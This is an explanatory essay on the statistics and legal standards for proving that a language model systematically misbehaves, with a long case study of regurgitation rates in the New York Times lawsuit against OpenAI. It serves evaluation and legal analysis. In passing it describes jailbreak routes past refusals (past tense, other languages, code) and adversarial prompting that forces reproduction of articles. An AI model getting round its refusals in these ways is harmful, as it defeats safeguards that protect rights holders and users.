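# What evidence should establish that an AI model systematically exhibits a prohibited behaviour

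## What a finding about a model's behaviour claims

A large language model generates text one word fragment at a time, usually choosing each at random from candidates weighted by probability, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Courts, regulators, buyers and researchers still have to reach conclusions about such systems. A publisher may want a court to hold that a chatbot copies its articles. A job applicant may suspect that a screening tool disfavours older people, and a government department may refuse to buy a model that pushes a political line. An adverse finding is a formal conclusion, with consequences, that a model exhibits a behaviour that a law, contract or policy prohibits.

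Most adverse findings concern a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a given way under stated circumstances. People must infer a disposition from outputs because they cannot observe it directly. The statistics for that inference are mostly old and simple, and the law has settled rules about how sure a decision-maker must be. Much of the difficulty comes earlier, because accusers have often not said exactly what they are asserting.

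### Why one bad output is weak evidence

A model can answer the same request differently each time because the software samples its answers partly at random. Operators control this randomness mainly with a setting called temperature. At zero the software always takes the most likely continuation, and at higher values it more often takes a less likely one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling). An AI judge labelled each answer a refusal, a partial compliance or a full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label from seed to seed, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics chips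 and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that definition, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A single transcript is therefore especially weak evidence of a model's tendency in a dispute about copying. The four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models' answers vary as much.

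Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the request is phrased. Attackers have got past refusals by putting the same request in the past tense, in another language or in code. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) analyses tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It concludes that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, how the testers elicited the behaviour, the scoring rule, the kind of threat they had in mind and how they sampled, so it is not a property of the model itself.

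### Four things an accuser might mean

Someone who says that a model "does X" may mean that it did X once, that it does X at a given rate, that X happens more often than with another group, model or product, or that a person who tries hard enough can get the model to do X. These claims need different evidence, and proving one often does not prove the others.

A claim of occurrence is about a specific event. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) separates yes-or-no questions about such events from statistical properties of a whole distribution of behaviours, and puts fairness, robustness and non-discrimination in the second group. A good record can settle a question about an event, such as whether protected data left a company's systems last Tuesday. But an ordinary log may show that an AI agent sent a message without showing that the contents were legally protected or that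 the recipient was outside the company. Janssen therefore requires the record to connect what happened to the legal category and to the relation that decides the answer, such as who authorised it or what it derived from. When the record does this, one event may be enough for the accuser, because the owner of a leaked file suffers the loss however rare such leaks are.

A rate claim is about the distribution of a model's outputs, so a single bad output can count in the model's favour. Suppose testers disagree about whether a model violates a rule on 1 percent of prompts or on half a percent. In a test of 520 prompts, they would expect about five violations at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Finding exactly one therefore favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven on Kaur's formula.

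Comparative claims need more prompts, because both rates carry sampling error. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no violations below 5 percent when a model's true rate is 1 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that one model's rate is half another's requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. An evaluation can easily be large enough to show that a product breaks a fixed limit but much too small to show that it is worse than its rivals.

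One reproducible success is enough to prove that determined effort can bring out a behaviour, just as one is enough to prove that the behaviour occurs. But it is little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that adversarial testers who keep changing their prompts until the model fails will find vulnerabilities, but cannot turn the results into a failure rate. Under Kaur's counting rule, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. To repeat the trial, someone must start again with a different operator or seed.

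A successful attack does not always show that a model is worse than it should be. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign works against 90 percent of models with an unacceptable level of risk and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so success multiplies the odds that the target is unacceptable by nine. If the campaign instead worked against 85 percent of acceptable models, success would multiply those odds by only about 1.06. However, eliciting the prohibited behaviour sometimes takes little effort. Among the cases where Larsen saw any compliance, a user who simply repeated the request would typically have needed two tries.

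### What a complete finding names

A finding about a model's disposition can be checked only if it includes the model version and its settings, the prompt population, the definition of a violation, the grader, the rate with its uncertainty, and the threshold. Here is an invented example: "We drew 1,200 prompts at random from users' requests for news. Version 3.1, at temperature 1 and with no added instructions, reproduced at least 50 consecutive words of a protected article in response to 24 of them. We identified violations by exact text matching. The rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 3.0 percent, and the permitted maximum is 1 percent."

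A finding should specify the model's version because developers change their products, sometimes without changing the name. It should also specify the settings because they can affect how consistently the model behaves. Larsen found that, for one of the four models, the share of requests whose label varied between seeds rose from 5 percent at temperature 0 to 24 percent at temperature 1.

The prompt population is the set of inputs that the tested sample is meant to represent. Testers often leave it unstated, and a published list of attack prompts does not represent ordinary use. Kaur compared two widely used lists with 9,089 real user queries and found the listed prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The listed prompts may well resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. A model's rate of prohibited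 behaviour on the test prompts sets no limit on its rate on the prompts that matter unless some argument links the two sets.

A measured failure rate can depend more on how failure is defined than on which model is tested. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts about safety and security 100 times each on several models, including Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Counting only harmful answers, Gemma failed 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3 percent, a ratio of about 4. When Broadwater also counted answers that gave no harmful help but never explicitly refused, the rates rose to 19.5 and 1.7 percent, and the ratio to more than 11. Adding incoherent answers, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowered the ratio to 2.5. Each ratio is correct under its own definition, so a litigant who could define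 failure after seeing the data could pick the ratio that best suited their case.

The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation, and graders make mistakes. The threshold is the rate above which a behaviour becomes a breach. Sometimes the law sets it at zero, and the finding is then just that the behaviour occurred. More often nobody has set a threshold, so a measured rate of 2 percent isn't enough to determine whether the model is in breach.

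Developers rarely publish even the numerical items on this list. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both violations and trials.

### The arithmetic of samples

A violation rate from a sample is an estimate. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with it, and a 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions. For a proportion *p* in *n* independent trials, the usual approximation is *p* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Twenty violations in 100 trials give a rate of 20 percent, plus or minus about 8 points, and the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points with 2,000 violations in 10,000 trials. The approximation fails when violations are few, so statisticians then use the exact Clopper–Pearson method. Kaur applies it to Anthropic's published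 result for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The estimate is 1.2 percent and the interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as one prompt in 300 or as high as one in 32.

When a test finds no violations, the rule of three estimates how high the true violation rate could still be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3 percent, and 520 clean trials with a rate as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The next table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a violating model passes a test with no violations.

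| True violation rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such suites are adequate for testing for common violations but nearly useless for showing that a model doesn't commit rare ones.

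All of this assumes independent trials, but testers routinely run each prompt several times. A hundred prompts run ten times each produce 1,000 outputs, but the ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble one another. The standard correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 outputs carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The equivalent number falls to 182 if ρ is 0.5, and to 100 if ρ is 1, where all answers to the same prompt get the same verdict. The same correction applies to prompts generated from a few templates. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence itself for the final interval.

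Anthropic's figure counts prompts, but it should count responses, because those are what users receive. Anthropic's testers sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported how many prompts had at least one bad response. Readers cannot work out from the published numbers what share of the responses were bad.

The value of repeated runs depends on what the finding is about. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The wider claim needs a wider interval because the test questions are themselves a sample, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without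 differing significantly in the population. Similarly, it is much easier to show that a model commits violations on 100 particular prompts than to show that it does so on requests of that kind in general.

Keller and colleagues recommend regression models that separate variation between questions from variation within each question. In one of their examples, AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of reasoning puzzles, but results varied more from puzzle to puzzle on one set, while the models were less consistent on any single puzzle in the other. Running each prompt more times helps mainly with inconsistency on a single prompt, while variation between prompts calls for more prompts. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026 in a notice, *Towards Best Practices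 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Running each prompt only a few times can miss failures, as Broadwater's experiments show. In three runs of each prompt at temperature zero, 81.7 percent of the prompt-and-model pairs produced no failures. With 100 runs, the share of failure-free prompts fell for every model, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs. A prompt that leads to a violation 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of producing none in three runs, but less than a 1 percent chance of producing none in 100.

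Running each prompt only a few times understates how many prompts can fail. Broadwater concludes in the shorter paper that shallow testing "systematically underestimates operational risk", but says in the fuller one only that it can. The weaker claim is right, because three runs and a hundred runs of the same prompts have the same expected average, though the average from three runs is noisier. In Broadwater's most striking contrast, GPT-OSS and Gemma scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 on the three-run test, yet failed 7.8 and 19.5 percent of the time over a hundred runs. Part of that gap comes from scoring, since an answer without an explicit refusal earned half a point in the three-run test but counted as a failure in the hundred-run test. With those half points restored, Gemma would score about 0.88 over the hundred runs, still far below 0.978, which suggests that the two tests differed in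 something besides the number of runs.

Selective reporting can do more damage than any of these problems. If a model's true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 10,000 attempts should expect about ten violations. All of them are genuine and would look damning in a complaint, but a reader who sees only those ten cannot tell the model from one with a 10 percent rate, which would produce about ten in 100 attempts. Cherry-picking means reporting the outputs that show a behaviour without the attempts that did not, and the remedy is to disclose the number of attempts, including those with other prompts and settings. Developers can cherry-pick too. A model with the same rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no violations, so a company that runs two such tests and publishes the better one has an 84 percent chance of reporting none.

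A rate of 1 in 1,000 can still be harmful. At 100,000 queries a day, it means about 100 violations daily, and a regulator might reasonably act on that. But the finding should be that the model violates the rule in 0.1 percent of cases, not that it does so routinely.

### Standards of proof and the two errors

A decision-maker can mistakenly condemn a compliant model or clear a violating one. For a given amount of evidence, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. How often each error occurs also depends on how common violations are. Suppose that 50 models in 1,000 violate a rule, and that a test flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the rest. It flags 45 violating models and about 48 compliant ones, so slightly less than half of the flagged models violate the rule.

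According to Kaur, the evidence for clearing a model must shift the odds by a factor equal to the starting odds of a violation multiplied by the relative harm of a wrong clearance. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as delaying a safe one, needs a hundredfold shift. If the test must distinguish a violation rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent, that takes 915 prompts with no violations. For rates a hundred times smaller, it takes about 92,000.

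Courts weigh the same trade-off, though without calculating it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be, allocates the risk of error between the parties. The default in American civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, meaning the fact must be more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the Court reaffirmed that default because it splits the risk of error roughly equally. The Court also rejected the argument that the standard should be higher because the employer controlled much of the evidence. A developer's control over its own logs would presumably not change the standard either.

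Clear and convincing evidence is a more demanding standard, which requires a fact to be highly probable. American courts apply it where a statute or the Constitution requires it, as in some free-speech cases, and occasionally where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship. An ordinary suit over a model's behaviour would seldom meet these conditions.

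These standards are not equivalent to statistical ones, and a 95 percent confidence interval does not mean a 95 percent probability of guilt. If a rule forbade bad responses to more than 1 percent of prompts like those given to Claude 2, a conventional significance test would not show a breach, because the interval for Claude 2, 0.33 to 3.09 percent, includes the limit. But someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would, after seeing the same data, put the probability of a breach at about 76 percent. That might satisfy a court applying the preponderance standard, but would probably fall short of the clear and convincing standard.

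Substantial evidence is a lower standard, despite its name. Courts use it to review facts that a government agency has already found, and they ask only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to the Social Security Administration's decision to deny a man disability benefits for a period of years. The agency had relied on an expert who testified that 360,000 suitable jobs existed, citing official statistics and the expert's own surveys, but declined to hand over the surveys. The Court held that the expert's refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony, though it could count against an expert whose testimony was doubtful for other reasons. In a federal trial, the expert would have had to produce the data. An agency with hearing rules as informal as the Social Security Administration's could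 perhaps defend a finding about an AI model even if its testers kept their prompts secret. The developer would then be unable to check how many attempts the testers made to get the outputs they presented.

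## How often ChatGPT reproduces news articles

On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan. The newspaper accused them of copying millions of its articles to build their language models and selling products that sometimes reproduce the articles almost word for word. Other publishers brought similar suits, including the Daily News and seven sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. Judge Sidney Stein hears the cases together, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

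The parties call word-for-word reproduction of training text "regurgitation". They agree that it happens but disagree about how often. Frequency matters because OpenAI relies on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. One factor in fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original, and OpenAI argues that a chatbot that almost never reproduces articles cannot replace them. The publishers also allege other harms, for instance that ChatGPT's answers satisfy readers who would otherwise visit their sites, but regurgitation is the part of the dispute that both sides have tried to count.

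### A hundred examples and an unknown number of attempts

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contains a hundred examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, producing long passages of Times articles nearly verbatim. OpenAI (2024) replied in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these results, using prompts that contained parts of the articles. The Times answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that it had given GPT-4 only the first few words or sentences of each article.

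These accounts are compatible. Exhibit J shows that a person who tried could make GPT-4 reproduce those articles. It gives no success rate, because the Times did not say how many attempts had failed, but OpenAI's figure allows a rough estimate. If a hundred examples took between 10,000 and 90,000 attempts, about 0.1 to 1 percent succeeded. That rate is low enough to make the exhibit look misleading as a picture of ordinary use, yet it is hundreds or thousands of times higher than the rate OpenAI now reports from real chats. It would be higher if the Times had more successes than it printed.

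OpenAI may have got its figure from its own records. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, the publishers say the company searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the suit began (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Developers use the API to send prompts from their own software. The publishers also say OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, the Times's own files may be the best remaining record of how many attempts its consultant made.

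Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI urged Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J, and to let OpenAI's lawyers question the consultant under oath. OpenAI is right to ask on statistical grounds, because without the failed attempts nobody can tell whether GPT-4 reproduced one in ten of the articles the Times tried or one in a thousand, or how many prompts each success took.

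OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers' lawyers also failed to disclose that they had funded a key study they cited. It says the court granted its motion on the matter in October 2026 and the publishers withdrew the study.

At the start of a case, a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so Exhibit J did not need to show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. In April 2025, Stein let the claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement go forward and dismissed some others, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). Contributory infringement means helping someone else to infringe, in this case ChatGPT's users. Rates became important later, when OpenAI began to argue from the evidence that regurgitation was too rare to matter.

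### Twenty-four cases in 20 million chats

OpenAI made that argument on September 4, 2026, when it asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can grant only if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on four sets of measurements.

| Test | Size | Result |
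|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real chats for the publishers' works | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim cases |
| OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly selected works | Over 68,000 outputs | No cases |
| OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts on 19 randomly sampled works | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of a work's text |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis tried to force reproduction | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those |

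Only the first test measures what users received. Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is 0.00012 percent, or about one in 833,000. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of cases in such a sample runs from about 15 to 36, which corresponds to rates from one in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. The true rate could plausibly be 50 percent higher than the observed one, but sampling error alone is very unlikely to hide a rate ten times higher.

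A low rate can still produce many cases. The publishers say that OpenAI has stored tens of billions of consumer chats in compressed form. For every ten billion, the sample implies about 12,000 cases of regurgitation, with an interval from 7,700 to 17,900. The 1.4 billion conversations that OpenAI says the Times first demanded would contain about 1,700. These estimates hold only if the sample represents the stored chats, which the publishers deny.

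OpenAI reports that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates when they looked for their clients' works. For every 100 million conversations, the rates work out at 110 cases for the Times and the Daily News papers, 20 for Ziff Davis, eight for the Center for Investigative Reporting and two for The Intercept. In a sample of 20 million, the rate for the Times and the Daily News papers would mean 22 cases, close to the 24 that OpenAI's expert found. Since experts hired by opposing sides reached nearly the same count, it is unlikely that either badly misread the logs they were given.

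The other rates are harder to compare. The Intercept's rate must come from a larger set of conversations, which readers can infer only because it is below one case in 20 million. The publishers also own very different numbers of articles, and a publisher with few articles will have few matches even if ChatGPT reproduces each of them just as readily. OpenAI's public brief gives these rates without the counts behind them, an omission that Kaur found in nearly all developers' safety disclosures.

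The total depends on what counts as a case at least as much as on the arithmetic. OpenAI counted verbatim regurgitation, and the longest passages it mentions from the chats were 29 and 43 words long. Neither would count under a rule that required 50 consecutive words. The total might be much higher if close paraphrase were included, and the Times complains of close summaries as well as exact copies. OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts, and that Stein has already rejected the claim that its models infringe by summarising them. That may settle the legal question for most summaries, but near-verbatim text with a few changed words is neither a summary of facts nor an exact match.

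The company found even fewer cases for books. In the parallel suit by authors, OpenAI said that no more than 0.00007 percent of conversations reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words at a time, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

### What the prompting studies add

In the second test, OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the rule of three rules out rates above about one in 22,700 with 95% confidence. At the rate found in real chats, the expert would have expected fewer than 0.1 cases in that many outputs, so the test could not have distinguished that rate from zero.

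The outputs weren't independent either. There were about 96 for each work, and a model that hasn't memorised an article will fail to reproduce it however many times it is prompted. If the question is how many of the publishers' works ChatGPT can reproduce, the sample size is closer to the 710 works than to the 68,000 outputs. Finding no reproductions among 710 works would rule out only shares above about 0.42 percent. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 0.42 percent of those is about 45,000. A study with no positive results is therefore compatible with ChatGPT being able to reproduce tens of thousands of the articles in response to similar prompts.

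Some of the 710 works may not have been in the training data. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI says the publishers' experts trace only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works to training. If the expert sampled evenly from all the works, about 414 of the 710 would be among the 6.3 million. The upper limit for those works would then rise to about 0.7 percent.

For the third test, the expert tried harder but with fewer works, sending roughly 500 adversarial prompts for each of 19 works, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets. ChatGPT reproduced 2.3 percent of their text on average. That could mean that every article yielded a sentence or two, or that one yielded 44 percent of its text and the other 18 yielded nothing. In a copyright case, a long extract from one article is much better evidence of infringement than scattered phrases from many. The sample was also small.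 Even if the expert had extracted nothing from any of the 19 works, the same prompting might still have succeeded on up to about 15 percent of works overall.

The publishers' experts took the opposite approach, using over 250 million prompts. OpenAI stresses that they used models unavailable to the public and settings available only through the API, and that they reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works. Yet 2.6 percent of the Times's 6,030,928 asserted articles would be about 157,000. A per-work count may also affect damages, because the publishers want Stein to rule that statutory damages, which are fixed by law rather than by proven losses, should be counted per article and not per newspaper issue.

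OpenAI compares the average extract, under 4.4 percent of a work, with the 16 percent that plaintiffs' experts obtained in an earlier case about Google's book search, where an appeals court found fair use. The comparison helps OpenAI, but here too the average doesn't show how long the longest extracts were. Exhibit J was alarming because particular passages were long, and a hundred such passages would barely change an average over thousands of works.

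This forced prompting does not measure how often users see regurgitation. OpenAI is right that a rate from the publishers' prompts cannot be applied to ordinary chats. OpenAI also says that the experts already needed a copy of the article, because their prompts used its title, author or text. But a reader without a subscription can often see a headline, a byline and perhaps an opening paragraph, and it would be quite ordinary to type those into ChatGPT and ask for the rest. The useful test would use only prompts that such a reader could write.

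The forced studies are better evidence of what the models have stored, because a model cannot produce hundreds of words of a particular article by luck. But a publisher loses no readers when its own expert extracts the passages. OpenAI also built a filter to block regurgitation. A filter can stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles without removing them from the underlying model, and it may not apply when a developer uses the model through another route.

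### Counting only the chats that could have gone wrong

Most people use ChatGPT for tasks that don't involve news articles, such as writing an email, finding a recipe or coding. Including these conversations makes reproduction look very rare, even if the model often reproduces articles when users ask for them.

OpenAI's own figures allow a narrower calculation, limited to conversations related to the lawsuit. In November 2025, when it was trying to avoid handing over the 20 million chats, OpenAI (2025) told Stein that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent might support their claims. If so, at most 2,000 conversations were related to it. If all 24 cases were among those, the rate is at least 1.2 percent, about 10,000 times the headline figure. If all 24 were among the conversations that might support the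 publishers' claims, the rate is 2 percent for 1,200 conversations (0.006 percent) and 12 percent for 200 (0.001 percent).

These numbers are rough because the lawyers estimated the shares before the publishers had the logs, and because they estimated conversations that might support a claim rather than conversations in which someone asked for an article. Choosing chats because they look helpful to the publishers would also inflate the rate. A fair count would use the users' messages to identify every request for an article's text, before anyone looked at the answers, and then check how many requests produced the text. Neither side has published such a count.

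Some evidence suggests that the 24 cases do belong mostly to a small group of news-related chats. In their opening reports, the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert examined all 68 and concluded that in 63 of them the source would have been obvious to the user. OpenAI uses this finding to rebut a separate claim, that it concealed infringement by stripping authors' names and copyright notices from its training data. But if users could nearly always recognise the source, many had probably named the article or quoted from it.

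The share of all chats that contain copied text, combined with the number of users, indicates how much copied text reaches the public, so it bears on harm to the market. The share of requests for articles that lead to copying indicates how often ChatGPT copies when given the opportunity, which is what most people would mean by a disposition to copy. The first rate could be 0.00012 percent and the second 2 percent without contradiction. OpenAI says that it trains its models to refuse requests for articles, and only the second rate can show how well that training works.

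### Deleted, substituted and redacted logs

The publishers' main answer to OpenAI's figures is that the sample is unsound. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, reserving the right to ask for more. The smaller sample lost little precision. At the same rate, 120 million chats would have produced about 144 cases, plus or minus about 16 percent. If the sampling method was biased, a larger sample would have been just as biased.

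Deleted chats could have biased the sample. The publishers allege that, after the suit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held with chat history turned off. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs, and that more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample, about 5 percent, were gone by the time it produced the sample. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say it replaced over two million in total, or 10 percent of the sample, although the two figures they itemise add up to a minimum of only about 1.7 million.

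Substitution on this scale is unlikely to have hidden a common behaviour. If the true rate were ten times the reported one, the original 20 million conversations would have contained 240 cases. If two million of those conversations went missing, they would have had to contain nearly 220 of the cases, a rate about 90 times that in the rest. People who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat, but a ninetyfold difference would be surprising.

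The chats that users deleted before anyone drew the sample are a more serious gap, because there were billions of them. The publishers' filing gives the proportion, but it is redacted in the public version. If, for example, a third of all chats had been deleted and regurgitation was ten times as common in those as in the rest, the true rate would be about 4.8 per million. That is four times OpenAI's figure, but still only one conversation in about 208,000. The loss of API and business logs is a separate problem, because ChatGPT's consumer chats would not have represented them anyway.

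Redaction could have caused an undercount too. Before first delivering the sample in December 2025, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million logs that Wang mentioned at a hearing. She called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the period for gathering factual evidence ended. The publishers say many redactions remain, including those of their own names and web domains.

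Removing names breaks up passages that a search for identical text would otherwise find, especially in news articles, which are full of names. If the experts on both sides searched the same redacted text, they could agree with each other and both miss these passages. Removing publishers' names and domains also makes it harder to count requests for articles, the denominator of the more informative rate. Still, a regurgitation rate of even one conversation in 10,000 would mean that the sample contained 2,000 cases and the search missed almost 99 percent of them.

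The publishers also say that the substitutions left too few conversations in the sample that used ChatGPT's browsing function, which fetches web pages while answering a question, and that almost no other logs they received contain any. This would make it harder to detect an undercount of copying from fetched pages. Such an undercount would have less effect on claims that the models memorised articles in training.

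### The 78 million chats

The publishers' most damaging accusation is that OpenAI already had much better evidence. They say it built tools to study regurgitation in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and that it had 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed by June 2023, and another 10 million later. Meanwhile, OpenAI told the court that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and that building one would be costly. The publishers say they learned the truth only in April 2026, when OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco testified for a second time. Most of the testimony is redacted in the public version of their motion.

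In letters and hearings that the publishers quote, OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool of data as the 20 million sample, but were incomplete, unrepresentative and irrelevant. It also said that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question from the publishers' own. In May 2026, it told them that the set had been available for their inspection since April 2025, on a machine holding training data. The publishers reply that this makes no sense, since OpenAI had spent months resisting production, partly on privacy grounds.

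OpenAI's main objection to producing the sample of 20 million chats was also privacy, and it described its redactions as deliberately thorough. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the chats for matching strings of words and hand over only the relevant conversations. That would have protected most users, but the publishers could not have checked which passages the search had missed. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The proposal is also in some tension with a sworn statement from May 2025 that OpenAI would need to design a custom system for this kind of search, although searching a sample is easier than searching everything.

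Wang eventually ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that these predate the filter against regurgitation, yet they appear to contain it at a lower rate than the disputed sample. The experts identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, which matches the combined size of the 88 million logs and the 20 million sample. Even if all 68 came from the older logs, the rate there would be below 0.8 per million, compared with 1.2 per million in the disputed sample.

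That is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI chose the 20 million to hide regurgitation. It is not conclusive, because the publishers received the older logs late and may not have searched them as thoroughly, and those logs contain no browsing conversations. A low rate of regurgitation in the hidden data would not excuse hiding it, because opponents have good reason to distrust the findings of a litigant that can search its records only when it benefits.

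### What the publishers want the court to assume

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and by finding that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They also want the court to tell the jury of that finding and bar OpenAI from disputing it. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the motion became public.

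If a party loses electronic records and intended to deprive its opponent of them, federal rules let a court presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. The publishers need only prove that such intent was more likely than not. Other rules let a court treat facts as established when a party disobeys a court order. These remedies are meant to prevent litigants from benefiting from their misconduct. They would produce an adverse finding about ChatGPT without requiring anyone to measure how often it reproduces articles, and that finding would be hard to reconcile with the rates that OpenAI attributes to the publishers' own experts.

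The publishers would still like to use the 20 million chats for the limited purpose of showing how OpenAI's products work. Even an unrepresentative sample can prove that particular events happened, because each chat records one event, but it cannot support a rate, which is what OpenAI uses it for.

Excluding the sample would therefore hurt OpenAI more than the publishers, and might hurt it badly. The publishers argue that a defendant claiming fair use must prove there was no market harm. If they are right, the missing evidence about how often users receive copied articles counts against OpenAI, which deleted it, even if the court imposes no sanction.

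In their motion for summary judgment, the publishers avoid the question of frequency where they can. PPC Land reports that they seek judgment on copying at five stages, from acquiring articles to producing outputs. They seek judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, arguing that the output claims against OpenAI must wait for a decision on sanctions. For the Times and the Daily News papers, they ask for judgment only on works where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words. Other works would go to a jury. This is a sensible way to define a violation in advance, and it applies to text already in the defendants' files rather than text that a user prompted ChatGPT to produce.

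Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by November 11, 2026, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the publishers still described their motion as pending in September. OpenAI continued to rely on the disputed sample and repeated the figure of 24 cases in an October 23 filing, summarised in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026).

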